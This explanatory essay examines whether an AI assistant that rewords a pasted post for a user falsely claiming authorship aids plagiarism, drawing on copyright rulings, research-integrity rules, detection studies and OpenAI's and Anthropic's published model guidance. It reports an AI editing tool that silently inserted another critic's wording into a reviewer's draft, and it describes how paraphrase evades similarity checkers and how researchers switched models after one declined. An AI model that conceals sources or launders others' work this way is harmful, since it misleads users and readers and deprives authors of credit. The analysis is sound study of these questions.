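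Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, argued that many of its summaries put facts from the articles into "new and original sentences", the defence that matters most for a reworded post. Judge Colleen McMahon was not persuaded. She pointed to outputs that pasted in entire paragraphs, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025). One output, according to Diab, reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes. The publishers had also complained that Cohere's model copied their articles' organisation and writing style. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) adds that McMahon declined to set a minimum amount of copying.

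Of the 75 outputs the publishers gave as examples, 50 were verbatim copying and the other 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase, so it is hard to tell from the ruling how Judge McMahon would treat a paraphrase with no copied sentences. The ChatGPT Is Eating the World blog suggests that Cohere may have meant its argument to cover only summaries without copied text, but McMahon did not read it that way.

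In the ROSS case, the company's human contractors reworded thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, a legal research service, as questions. Headnotes are Westlaw editors' short summaries of points of law in court decisions. ROSS used the questions to train a rival search tool. The trial judge compared the questions with both the headnotes and the decisions that the headnotes summarised. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, reports that for 2,243 of a batch of 2,830 headnotes, the judge found the question so close to the headnote and so unlike the decision that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

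The comparison works because the court decisions show what a writer could have produced without seeing the headnotes. Pellerin could make the same kind of comparison if, for example, her library had published minutes of the meeting that ended the fees. A user who worked from the minutes would have the same facts as Pellerin but would be unlikely to open with the same joke.

On appeal, ROSS did not dispute the copying but argued that the headnotes were not original enough to protect, relying partly on merger. Under that doctrine, courts refuse to protect expression when an idea can be put in only a few ways, since the author would otherwise own the idea. The appeals court found that the legal points could be put in many ways, according to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*. In the title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance says that the court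 "gets merger wrong". For Pellerin, merger matters most in her plainest sentences. She had few ways to write that volunteers phoned the borrowers, but many ways to begin the post.

None of these rulings covers a complete rewording of a short essay. A full rewrite of Pellerin's post seems less likely to infringe than Cohere's near-copies, but more likely than the bullet-point summaries, because it keeps the post's length, tone and order.

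The user could still claim fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. Diab wrote in February 2026 that no court had yet decided whether an AI summary that resembles its source can be fair use. The court in ROSS has since rejected the defence, but that case concerned training a search tool, not publishing summaries. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the news publishers suing OpenAI were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling on 2 November 2026. A user who offers Pellerin's essay to the same readers for the same purpose, without adding comment, has a poor case on most of the factors. The user's best argument would be that Pellerin gives the essay away, so it is hard to show that she lost money.

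Pellerin would have even more trouble suing the company behind the assistant. McMahon held that a company can be liable if it knows or has reason to know of its users' infringement, but not if it only knows in general that users might infringe. In April 2026, the AI search company Perplexity argued that a newer Supreme Court decision, *Cox v. Sony*, rules out newspapers' claims of this kind against it (MLex, *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims*, 2026). Even under McMahon's test, a company could point out that the user had typed "I wrote this".

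### Why a missing byline is hard to sue over

Pellerin may mind losing credit more than being copied. US copyright law gives writers no general right to be credited for their work, though it gives that right to certain visual artists, such as painters and sculptors.

In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court limited the use of trademark law against uncredited copying. Fox had let the copyright lapse on a 1949 television series about the Second World War. Dastar bought tapes of the series, edited them and sold the result as its own production without crediting the original. Fox sued under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which prohibits false statements about the origin of goods. The Court held that the "origin" of a videotape is the company that produced the tape, not the person who created what is on it. It reasoned that trademark law would otherwise give authors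 a kind of copyright that never expired. Lower courts have generally applied the decision to works still in copyright as well, so Pellerin would probably lose a Lanham Act claim that the user had misstated the origin of the post.

State law is unlikely to help either. The publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by using its articles. Stein (2025) dismissed that claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* because federal copyright law displaces state claims that protect essentially the same rights.

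The closest thing American writers have to a law about bylines is a rule in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against removing copyright management information, which includes the author's name and the title. The Act also prohibits distributing copies without that information. Stein's opinion sets out what a plaintiff must show about the distribution:

- The work carried copyright management information.
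- The defendant distributed the work or copies of it.
- The defendant knew that someone had removed or altered the information without permission.
- The defendant knew, or had good reason to know, that the distribution would cause, help or hide an infringement.

Pellerin could easily argue that the user knew her byline was missing, because the user left it out. She would have a harder time showing that the reworded post is a copy of hers. In April 2025 Stein dismissed claims of this kind because the chatbots' outputs were only excerpts of news articles, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). In December he let Ziff Davis's claim proceed because it alleged that OpenAI had distributed complete copies. The more an assistant rewords a post, the less the result looks like a copy with the name removed. And if the new version takes only the facts, it doesn't infringe,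 so leaving out her name can't conceal any infringement.

Judges also disagree about whether missing information is enough of an injury to sue over. McMahon dismissed the news site Raw Story's case against OpenAI because she saw no concrete harm, whereas Stein allowed such claims in the *New York Times* case, as Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) lists the Raw Story case as under appeal in July 2026.

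France's Intellectual Property Code gives authors a right to respect for their name and authorship. They cannot sell this right, and it never expires. If Pellerin were French and had sold her post to a magazine, the magazine could decide who might adapt it, but she could still insist on having her name on the adaptation.

The French right belongs to the author of a work, so it would not help her against someone who took only her facts. The EU's rules for press publishers have a similar limit. In a dispute between Google and a Hungarian publisher, an adviser to the EU's highest court wrote that a chatbot may infringe if it reuses an article's form of expression "in a recognisable manner", but that anyone may use the facts. His opinion does not bind the court, which had not yet ruled when TechCentral.ie's *Setback for Google* reported the opinion.

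### Plagiarism rules cover the ideas as well

The US government's rules on misconduct in research funded by the Public Health Service, revised in 2024, define plagiarism as taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. Of these, copyright can protect only the words.

The rules mention verbatim and nearly verbatim copying that misleads readers about who contributed what. They don't mention close paraphrase, so an investigator would probably have to treat a thorough rewording as taking ideas or results. A finding of misconduct also requires that the researcher acted at least recklessly, so some of the bad paraphrases that the Office of Research Integrity shows to students might not count as misconduct.

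Publishers are often more explicit about paraphrasing. Elsevier's ethics policy counts paraphrasing substantial parts of someone else's paper without attribution as plagiarism. The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which many European universities and funders follow, defines plagiarism as using other people's work or ideas without properly crediting the source.

Under definitions like these, a student who handed in even the two-sentence version of Pellerin's findings without naming her would be plagiarizing. The university wouldn't need to work out which parts of her post copyright protects. Pellerin also wouldn't need to have registered her copyright, which US authors generally must do before they sue for infringement.

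But if the user runs a hardware shop and puts the reworded post on its website, no university or journal has any authority over them. Pellerin could write to the shop or complain in public. Her only other recourse is copyright law, which protects her least when the rewording is thorough.

### Authors who reword their own work

Text recycling is an author's reuse of their own earlier published wording in a new work. Some people call it self-plagiarism, which the US misconduct rules expressly exclude from research misconduct. The stricter European code treats republishing substantial parts of one's own work without acknowledging the original as an unacceptable practice.

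The Text Recycling Research Project, a group of US scholars who study how researchers reuse their own writing, advises that reuse is acceptable if the text is accurate and suits the new work, and if reusing it does not infringe copyright or violate a publisher's policy. Researchers should not mislead editors or readers about how much of the work is new. The group also recommends keeping the same wording where consistency matters, as in a description of laboratory methods.

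That advice counts against rewording a passage only to lower its similarity score. If a chemist describes the same procedure differently in two papers, readers may wonder whether the procedure changed. The lower score can also mislead an editor into thinking the paper is mostly new. A note that the methods section comes from an earlier paper would serve readers and editors better. However, some journals still treat any high score as a problem, which pushes authors to reword.

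A rewording can do harm even when the authorship claim is true. A researcher who disguises an old paper to get it published again takes nobody else's credit but deceives the editor. Pellerin's version for the trade magazine doesn't have this problem, because the magazine knows it is getting a reworked post.

### McClatchy's reporters and their bylines

McClatchy, which publishes the *Miami Herald*, the *Kansas City Star* and other US newspapers, has used AI to repackage stories its papers had already published. The new versions carry the original reporters' names even if the reporters had no part in them, according to Straight Arrow News' *These newspapers are using reporters’ names on AI-written articles*, which relies on reporting by *TheWrap*. Unions at the *Herald*, the *Star* and the *Sacramento Bee* have filed grievances, and some journalists have withheld their bylines in protest.

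As the reporters' employer, McClatchy probably owns the copyright in their stories, so it can rework them or let someone else do so. It is also one of the publishers suing Cohere (Tobitt, 2025, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*). This is legally consistent because Cohere did not have the publishers' permission. Cohere may still be interested in McClatchy's practice, and in June 2026 a judge ordered the publishers to hand over their newsroom policies on AI (Weld, 2026, *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*).

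The reporters are complaining about getting credit for sentences they did not write, and blame for any mistakes in them, not about losing credit to McClatchy. The company can change a story because it owns it, but that does not make the reporter the author of the new version.

A *Herald* reporter, like Pellerin as a city employee, could truthfully type "I wrote this" above the original story but would probably still need permission to publish a reworded version elsewhere. If a McClatchy editor typed "we own this," that could be true even if nobody in the room had written the story.

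In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court held that publishers could not put freelancers' articles into databases as separate items without permission. Unless a freelancer has expressly transferred more rights, the publisher may use the article only as part of the issue it first appeared in, a revision of that issue or a later issue in the same series. An editor who asked an assistant to turn a freelancer's article into a new one might have neither written the article nor acquired the right to change it.

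## Why a rewrite can hide a source better than a verbatim copy

Verbatim copying is the most obvious way to take someone's writing, and it is the kind that both copyright law and text matching handle best. But when a user falsely claims to have written a text, an assistant may do more harm by rewording it than by repeating it. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Anyone can trace a verbatim copy by searching for one of its sentences, and a rewrite removes that trace.
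2. The user already has the text, so an assistant that repeats it adds almost nothing, while one that rewords it supplies concealment the user lacked.
3. A rewrite makes the false authorship claim easier to believe.
4. The author is less likely to find out.
5. An author who does find out has to argue about similarity, because there is no identical copy to point to.

### Searching for a sentence

If the text were copied unchanged, a reader could probably find Pellerin's blog by searching for the belt sander line, but the assistant's version no longer contains that line.

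In *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, Hong (2025), an associate editor of a scientific journal, reports handling more than 20 manuscripts that turned out to be AI rewrites of published papers. They scored about 2% to 5% for similarity in iThenticate, while genuine manuscripts usually score 10% to 15%, so the fakes looked more original than genuine ones.

Hong still caught the fakes. Their structure, methods and even figures closely followed the originals, and the named authors did not exist. A very low score might make an experienced editor suspicious, but the Surrey manuscripts scored no lower than genuine papers usually do, so a careful rewrite can look normal. Hong considers these the easy cases because each fake copied a single paper, and expects fakes that mix several papers to be much harder to catch.

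Gupta and Pruthi had similar trouble finding the sources of the AI-written research documents that their experts had identified as plagiarised. Turnitin found none of them. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, suggested four or five related papers for each document and included the true source only once.

The premise therefore holds for searches that rely on wording, but a reader who knows the source can still recognise it in a rewrite. The premise also holds only if a search can reach the source. If Pellerin had published her post only in a paper newsletter, a search would miss the verbatim copy too.

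### What the assistant adds

Suppose the user asks the assistant to lay out the post for a newsletter without changing a word. The assistant returns the same 900 words the user already had. The user could have pasted them into the newsletter in a few seconds, so refusing would do little to protect Pellerin.

The assistant rewords the post in seconds. Doing it by hand would take the user much longer, and they would need to write well enough to produce something worth publishing.

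OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, has a transformation exception that lets a model paraphrase restricted content the user has supplied. This makes sense if the concern is that the model will give people text they couldn't otherwise get, because the user already has the text. But a plagiarist who has the text still needs a version that can't be traced to its source, and a paraphrase can provide one.

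A verbatim copy may be more harmful than a rewrite when the user does not already have the text. For example, an assistant that recites a paywalled article on request gives the user access to writing they would otherwise have to pay for.

### Belief, discovery and proof

Most readers never check who wrote a blog post, so they would believe the user's claim about either version. But an editor who searches for a sentence from the verbatim copy finds Pellerin's name and a date two years earlier. The same search with a sentence from the rewrite finds nothing, which the editor may take as a sign that the user is honest.

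The prose would not necessarily raise suspicion. Readers recruited by Wahle and colleagues gave even GPT-3's paraphrases 4.2 out of 5 for fluency. However, Hong's fakes contained vague substitutes for standard scientific terms, and some of their references were irrelevant. A clumsy rewrite can therefore make the claim less believable than a verbatim copy would. A simple question about the tile saw can also undermine the claim, because the user could not answer it whether the text was reworded or copied. This premise is weaker than the first two.

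Whether an author discovers a reworded copy depends largely on luck. According to The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, University of Michigan data scientist Elle O'Brien was looking through recent citations of her research when she found a paper that looked like a rewording of one she had co-written. Her co-author Grischa Liebel said it read as if someone had asked ChatGPT to rephrase their paper and change nothing else. The fake's listed authors did not exist, and its references seemed designed to raise other researchers' citation counts.

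Liebel then quickly found the originals of 15 fake papers on SSRN, a site for research papers, by searching for distinctive terms that a language model would be unlikely to change. This is good evidence that people can trace rewritten research once they are suspicious. But O'Brien became suspicious because the fake cited her. Blog posts rarely have reference lists, and if Pellerin set up an alert for one of her sentences, the rewrite would not trigger it.

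A recognisable copy can also hurt the original author. Retraction Watch's *News outlet killed story on plagiarism allegations* recounts the case of Vijayalakshmi S, an economics researcher in India. A journal rejected her paper because it closely matched a study already published under other people's names. That study was her own work, which someone had stolen, and a paper mill (a business that produces papers for sale) had sold places on its list of authors. The match could prove the theft, but it first made her look like the plagiarist. A thorough rewrite of the stolen paper might have spared her that. The published version has since been retracted.

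Proof becomes harder when the wording changes. With a verbatim copy, Pellerin could put the two posts side by side. With a paraphrase, she would need to persuade someone that the resemblance is too close. Gupta and Pruthi gave their experts a five-point scale for this:

- A score of 5 meant that every part of a proposed method corresponded to something in one or two earlier papers.
- A score of 4 meant that the proposal borrowed a significant portion of its method from two or three earlier papers.
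- A score of 3 meant decent similarity but no exact match with a limited set of papers.

The researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. That threshold is sensible, but an accused author could argue at length about whether a portion is "significant". Besides the documents that the source papers' authors confirmed as plagiarised, another six scored 4 or 5, but the team could not reach the authors who might have confirmed them.

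### How Sportico recognised its own figures

On 13 May 2026, the sports business site Sportico published an analysis of parlays on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade on the outcomes of future events. A parlay is a bet that pays out only if several predictions all come true. Two days later, according to Awful Announcing (2026), a Sports Illustrated affiliate site published an article with the same figures and analysis without crediting Sportico for them.

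Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data* reported that people using Kalshi's app and website had lost roughly $117 million on parlays in four months, including at least $35 million in estimated fees. It credited the data to Dune, a company that makes Kalshi's trade history public. It named Sportico only as the source of a quotation from the previous year.

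Dan Bernstein, one of the two Sportico writers, recognised the material. On 17 May he accused Sports Illustrated of "stealing data only you've reported" and added that its article had copied his request for comment. The article disappeared within about 90 minutes.

Dune's records are public, so another analyst could in principle have reached the same total. But the records don't show which bettors are ordinary customers, so someone had to work out how to identify them. The Sports Illustrated article called takers, the people who accept a quoted price, a "near-perfect stand-in" for retail users. ReadWrite's *Kalshi retail losses debate draws growing scrutiny* reports that Bernstein later called takers "an almost perfect proxy" for the same group, which is the same reasoning in different words.

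The article also said that Kalshi declined to comment. If the writer never contacted the company, the writer was claiming someone else's reporting. Similarly, Pellerin's post says that "we" phoned the borrowers, which would be untrue in the user's version unless the user removed the first person.

Sports Illustrated said the affiliate's publisher had broken its rules on AI, but its statement did not explain how. The site's editor-in-chief told Front Office Sports that the writer was a real person and that the matter "was brought to our attention" (*Sports Illustrated Defends Its Standards After Plagiarism Incident*, 2026). The case shows which traces of a source can survive in an uncredited article, but not whether anyone told an AI assistant "I wrote this".

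The data was the only surviving trace of the source, and it was enough because Bernstein saw the article and knew the numbers well. Pellerin would probably recognise her 44 tools out of 63 just as quickly, but she might never see the hardware shop's website, which gets far fewer visitors than Sports Illustrated.

### How a reader recognised a book review

The *New York Times* published Alex Preston's review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her* on 6 January 2026. Late in March, a reader told the paper that the review resembled Christobel Kent's in the *Guardian* from the previous August. Preston, a freelancer, told TheWrap that he had improperly used an AI editing tool on a draft he had written and failed to catch the overlapping language. The *Times* added a note to the review and stopped using him.

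According to Preston, he had written a draft and did not notice that the tool had added parts of a review to it, so the false claim was not deliberate. If that is right, rewording can also hide a source from the user, who then does not know there is anyone to credit.

Shared wording was the surviving trace of the source. Graphic Online's *New York Times drops freelance journalist who used AI* reprints the *Guardian*'s comparison of the two reviews. Both reviews describe a character as lazy and Machiavellian. Kent's calls the novel "a song of love to a country of contradictions", and Preston's calls it "a love song to a country of contradictions". Both then describe the country as battered, divided, misguided and miraculous, in that order, although Preston's leaves out Kent's "war-torn".

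Ignoring punctuation, the longest run of words that the quoted passages share is six words long ("to a country of contradictions", then "battered"). A checker that is only guaranteed to catch runs of eight or more words could miss it, though a person who remembered Kent's ending would not need an exact match to recognize it.

This case supports the argument differently from the Sportico case. The reader could spot the source because the tool had kept so much of Kent's phrasing. If it had expressed her judgement in entirely new words, the reader would have seen two critics praising a novel for similar reasons, which is common. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times reportedly published book review of “Watching Over Her”* (2026) found that the copying was concentrated in one paragraph and noted that both reviews were mostly plot summary.

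Preston admitted using the tool, and Sports Illustrated removed the article almost at once, so neither case became a long dispute about similarity. An author whose work turns up on an obscure website with no editor to contact may find it much harder to get an answer.

### The cases nobody finds

When a reworded article escapes notice, it leaves no public case to study, so nobody can work out from the exposed cases how often this happens. If the *Times* reader had not known the *Guardian* review, Preston's article might still look original.

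Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of AI scandals in *AI in journalism*, many of which came to light through carelessness. Editors at one outlet became suspicious when a supposed journalist sent an invoice in a different name. Another site published an article that began with a message from an AI tool saying it was ready to write. Most of these cases involve invented authors or undisclosed AI use rather than reworded sources, but they show how much the public record depends on mistakes.

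Hong's 20 manuscripts and Liebel's 15 fake papers also don't show whether rewrites are usually easy to catch or whether a large number have gone undetected.

### Does a verbatim copy cost the author more?

A verbatim copy can damage sales more than a rewrite can. Someone who wants to read a particular novel will be satisfied by a free copy, but not by a reworded version. The same is true of poems, jokes and much good journalism, which people read for the writing. Pellerin's opening joke is better than the assistant's version, and a reader who enjoys her style loses something in the rewrite.

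Other readers only want the information, such as whether dropping late fees works, and either version will give them that. Bernstein told Harrison Dupré, in *Sports Illustrated Just Deleted Every Article by One of Its Writers*, that the idea that a plagiarised version might appear above his own in Google, or that people might cite it instead of his, frustrated him. Sports Illustrated's roughly 200 affiliate sites benefit from the magazine's strong position in search results, so a rewrite on one of them could easily attract more readers than the original.

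The objection is right about sales in many cases, but it does not justify rewording the text. A user who has pasted the whole text can already publish it verbatim. Rewording it does not prevent that harm, and it makes another possible by helping the user hide the source.

### Is restating ideas simply how knowledge spreads?

Teachers, journalists and researchers restate other people's findings every day, and people benefit from it. An assistant that refused to reword published texts would be much less useful to a student making notes or a librarian explaining Pellerin's results to a committee.

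But knowledge can spread with the author's name attached. Predicted's newsletter article *Do parlays pay the bills* gave the same Kalshi figures and credited them to "Sportico's analysis". Its readers got the information and knew where to find the original work.

Credit also helps readers judge whether a claim is true. Anyone who doubts the $117 million figure needs to know how the analysts separated ordinary customers from professional traders. The Sports Illustrated article referred such readers to Dune's raw data without mentioning the analysts. Similarly, a tool library that wanted to copy Pellerin's scheme could ask her how many volunteers it took, but the user would give no answer or invent one.

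The objection therefore succeeds against a general suspicion of paraphrase, but not against the complaint about hiding the source.

### Could the user simply use another tool?

Rewording software is older than ChatGPT. Text spinners replace words with synonyms, often producing "tortured phrases", strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "tardy charges" for "late fees". The publisher Sage retracted one paper and suggested that tortured phrases could indicate the use of a language model. According to AcademicJobs' *Retraction Correction Reveals Tortured Phrases in Scientific Writing Predate AI Language Models*, the research-fraud investigator Guillaume Cabanac objected that the paper predated ChatGPT, and he reproduced the phrases with the program Spinbot but not with GPT models. Sage corrected the retraction notice.

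Plagiarists had tools such as article spinners before they had AI assistants, but those tools left obvious marks on the text. An assistant helps a plagiarist much more if the alternative is a spinner than if it is another good language model.

Users who are refused may try another model. Gupta and Pruthi used GPT-4o to write the plagiarised proposals for their experiment because Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined. One assistant's refusal may therefore delay a determined user by only a minute or two. That weakens the case for refusing based on consequences alone, especially when a refusal might insult an honest author.

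An assistant that knowingly helps disguise a stolen article is not excused because the user could have found help elsewhere, just as a ghostwriter would not be. Some users are also less determined to hide the source, and a person who half believes that rewording makes copying acceptable might add a credit if the assistant suggested one.

### When a rewrite becomes new work

A rewrite that clearly credits its source is not laundering, because the reader knows whose work it is. Credit does not settle whether the rewrite infringes copyright.

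A rewrite can also become new work if the writer adds reporting or analysis and does not hide what came from someone else. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* attributes the $117 million finding to a recent analysis, then presents its own study of how ordinary users fare. Kalshi attacked the institute's method, a criticism that would not apply to someone who only rewords an article, because they have no method of their own.

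Suppose the user runs another tool library and tries Pellerin's idea. They phone borrowers, count the returned tools and write about the differences, mentioning Pellerin's post as the inspiration. An assistant that helps with this is helping with the user's own work, even if it includes some of Pellerin's facts.

Small additions do not have this effect. If the user adds a paragraph about their shop, the other 900 reworded words are still Pellerin's. Blending in a second person's post does not help either, because it takes from two authors and makes the sources harder to find. The assistant cannot supply the missing experience. Its only information about the user's borrowers comes from the user, so any new results it adds would be made up.

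The table compares four things the user could publish under their own name.

| What the user publishes | How easy it is to trace | What the assistant adds | Harm to Pellerin | Harm to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy without credit | Easy: one search may find her blog | Almost nothing | Loses credit and perhaps visitors, but has clear evidence | Misled about the author, but can check |
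| Credited paraphrase | Very easy: the text names her | A clearer or shorter version | Keeps credit, but may lose visitors or object to an unlicensed adaptation | Little, if the paraphrase is accurate |
| Uncredited close paraphrase | Hard: only details such as the 44 tools remain | New wording that hides the source | Loses credit, probably without knowing | Misled about the author and whose experience it describes, with no easy way to check |
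| New work from the same facts, with credit for them | Easy: the text says where the facts came from | Help with the user's own material | Little, and she may gain readers | Little, if the new material is true |

The uncredited close paraphrase is the worst of the four for traceability and for how much the assistant contributes, though not always for the author. A novelist would probably rather find a clumsy paraphrase of one chapter than the whole book free online.

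So the "stronger" claim holds when the user already has the text, falsely claims to have written it, and means to publish the result without credit. It is strongest for a short, searchable text with few distinctive details, such as an opinion piece, because little remains to identify the source once the wording changes. It is weaker for an article built on exclusive data, because its author may recognise the data in any wording.

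The claim fails when the assistant supplies a text the user could not otherwise get, or when readers would pay mostly for the original wording. It also fails when the user really is the author, because the rewrite then hides no one else's work. The only concerns then are whether the rights holder permits the rewrite and whether an editor expects something new.

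## What assistants are told to assume and what they did in tests

An assistant that rewords Pellerin's post for the user may be doing what its maker asked. OpenAI (2025) tells its models to assume that users have the rights to the text they paste. Anthropic asks Claude to consider how likely the user's story is to be true, which usually leads to the same result if nothing in the message looks suspicious. Both companies have good reasons to trust users, but those reasons are weaker for rewording than for most other editing.

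### OpenAI's rule for text that the user supplies

In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Developers and users cannot override rules at the highest level, root. Two root rules matter for Pellerin.

One OpenAI rule requires the model to respect creators and their intellectual property rights while still trying to help. OpenAI gives the examples of a user who asks for a song's full lyrics and another who wants to read a paywalled news article. The model should decline both requests and offer something else, such as an analysis of the song's themes. Neither user has the text, and both want the model to supply it.

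The other rule is the transformation exception, for users who already have the text. The model should comply with limited requests to transform what the user has pasted, even if it would normally have to withhold the result. Paraphrasing is on OpenAI's list of acceptable transformations, along with translating, summarising, formatting and correcting grammar. The exception has limits:

- The model may work only with what the user has pasted. It may not add new disallowed material or fill in missing parts.
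- It may not use a title or web address to fetch disallowed text.
- It may not correct or clarify instructions for doing something harmful.
- Policies on anything other than restricted or sensitive content still apply in full.

OpenAI's examples of the exception are translating a question about buying cannabis into German and turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet. Neither involves another writer's work. But OpenAI also tells the model to assume that the user has "the rights and permissions to provide the content", which suggests that the exception covers copyrighted text.

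A model that follows the rule should assume that the user has the rights to Pellerin's post even if the user pastes it without saying who wrote it, so the user gains very little by lying. The model is to assume that the user has permission to use the post, not that the user wrote it.

A copyright line in the pasted text may not change much either. OpenAI gives quoted text no authority over the model, so the model need not obey a notice just because it forbids copying. The notice could still be evidence that the text belongs to someone else, but the rule doesn't specify how much evidence should overturn the assumption.

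OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, with an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). "I wrote this" may be such a premise, although the announcement does not mention claims users make about themselves.

The version of 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of the changes listed in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) concerns pasted text. The blogger thezvi compared the new version with an older one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in practice. The transformation exception probably remains, perhaps in different words.

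### How well OpenAI's reasons fit rewording

OpenAI's main reason for the exception is that a user who already has a text can do little extra harm with a transformed version. This is convincing when the danger is in the information the text contains. Someone who pastes in a list of phone numbers already has them, so putting them into a spreadsheet reveals nothing new.

The reason is less convincing when the transformation itself creates the danger, as it does for a plagiarist who needs an untraceable version. OpenAI accepts elsewhere in the same rule that transforming a text can make it more harmful. A user who pastes in faulty weapon instructions already has them, but the model is not allowed to correct them, because the corrected version would be more dangerous.

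Rewording a stolen blog post does something similar, though the potential harm is much smaller than with a bomb. The comparison is not OpenAI's, but it shows that the relevant question is what the new version allows the user to do. The fact that the user already has the original settles that question only for some requests.

OpenAI also argues that many simpler tools can perform the same transformations, such as encoding, formatting, spell-checking and translation. The exception also permits paraphrasing, but OpenAI doesn't include it in these examples. The omission may be accidental, but the argument is weaker for paraphrasing because older rewording tools, unlike spell-checkers, often left tortured phrases behind.

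Another reason is that these transformations have many legitimate uses. A content moderator, for example, may need a model to translate or classify abusive messages, and a model that refused would be no help. This is a strong argument for the exception in general. Legitimate uses of rewording would include a student making notes or Pellerin preparing her piece for the trade magazine.

OpenAI's best reason is that the model often lacks the context to judge whether the user has permission. Demanding proof of authorship would inconvenience honest writers and stop few liars, who could paste the text again with a more convincing explanation. OpenAI relies instead on its terms of use, which forbid violating other people's rights, and on measures outside the model. It may block specific requests, monitor for unusual activity and respond to reports of unauthorised content.

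Monitoring might catch an account that rewords 300 articles in a day, but it is unlikely to catch a single reworded post about belt sanders. Pellerin also cannot report the rewrite unless she finds out about it.

Assistants also lack context to different degrees. An assistant told only "I wrote this" is justified in accepting the claim, but not if the user has just explained that the post is Pellerin's.

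### Other rules that could stop a rewrite

OpenAI tells its models to refuse when a user indicates illicit intent, even if they would give the same help in another context. In one example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius if the user merely asks for it, but not if the user wants to know how much explosive to buy. Under the same principle, a model could reword a post for one user and refuse another who said they planned to steal it.

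It is less clear whether taking credit for someone else's work counts as illicit. It plausibly does if the rewrite infringes copyright, but plagiarism without infringement may not break any formal rule outside a university or a newsroom.

In its October 2025 rules, OpenAI wants the model to assume the best and comply when the user's intent is unclear, and never to ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A model following these rules therefore could not make its help depend on the answer to "Did you really write this?" It could still ask what the new version was for if the answer would help it do the job, since a magazine piece and a set of notes need different rewrites.

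The table applies these rules to four messages.

| What the user sends | What the October 2025 rules seem to require |
|---|---|
| Pellerin's post, with "I wrote this, make it read differently" | Reword it |
| The same post and instruction, with no claim of authorship | Reword it, assuming the user has the rights |
| Only the web address of a paywalled article, with a request to reword it | Decline to fetch the article |
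| Pellerin's post, with "Joan Pellerin wrote this and I want to publish it as mine" | Probably refuse, if taking the credit counts as illicit |

The last row is the least certain because a model could apply the transformation exception literally and reword the post, since the user supplied it, despite the user's stated plan. But the exception leaves OpenAI's other policies in force, so a model that ignored the plan would be applying the exception more broadly than OpenAI does.

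OpenAI's usage policies, which are rules for customers, also ban other misuse, such as spam and scams. OpenAI explains that such bans are hard to enforce through the model's behaviour because they concern what people do with the text afterwards. The same is true of plagiarism, because the reworded post is the same whether the user keeps it as private notes or later puts it on the hardware shop's website.

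The October 2026 version may support a fuller response to users who are mistaken rather than dishonest. According to thezvi, under this version the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, while leaving the decision to the user. Someone who believes that rewording a post makes it their own might want to know that it does not.

The new values do not determine how a model should respond to a user who already knows that. Being faithful to this user's intent would mean rewording the text well enough to hide its source, which conflicts with minimising harm.

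### How Anthropic treats the same claim

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats even a user's unverified claim as evidence that can make an innocent explanation more or less likely.

Anyone can type "I wrote this", so the claim helps distinguish authors from plagiarists only if authors make it more often, and they may not. An author who wants a paragraph tightened has little reason to mention having written it, whereas a plagiarist who expects an awkward question does. The better reason for trusting users is that people who ask for help with a piece of writing have probably written it, even if they don't say so. Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might send the same message, which takes these ordinary users into account.

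A user who gives false context shares responsibility for the result, so the assistant deserves less blame for an honest mistake. This is not a reason to believe the user, because shared responsibility does not make the claim more likely to be true. At most, it affects how much checking we can reasonably expect of an assistant given a plausible story.

In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to consider its counterfactual impact, meaning how much difference its help makes compared with what would have happened anyway. OpenAI's point about users who already have the text is the same kind of argument, but OpenAI has applied it once, to a whole class of tasks, while Anthropic leaves Claude to apply it to each request. Claude could decide that correcting Pellerin's spelling makes almost no difference to a plagiarist but that rewording her post makes a large difference.

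thezvi describes the wider contrast as one between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. Rules have an advantage here. OpenAI argues that spelling out default behaviour makes a model more predictable, and an honest author would rather know in advance that the assistant will edit a draft. Case-by-case judgement is more useful when the evidence points against the user, because the assistant does not have to fit the case into an exception written mainly for other problems.

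For a user who pastes in Pellerin's post with no byline, the two approaches probably lead to the same rewrite.

Neither document proves how a model behaves. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced a set of tests to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. Two independent studies come closer to Pellerin's problem, although neither reproduces it.

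### Requests to repeat and requests to paraphrase

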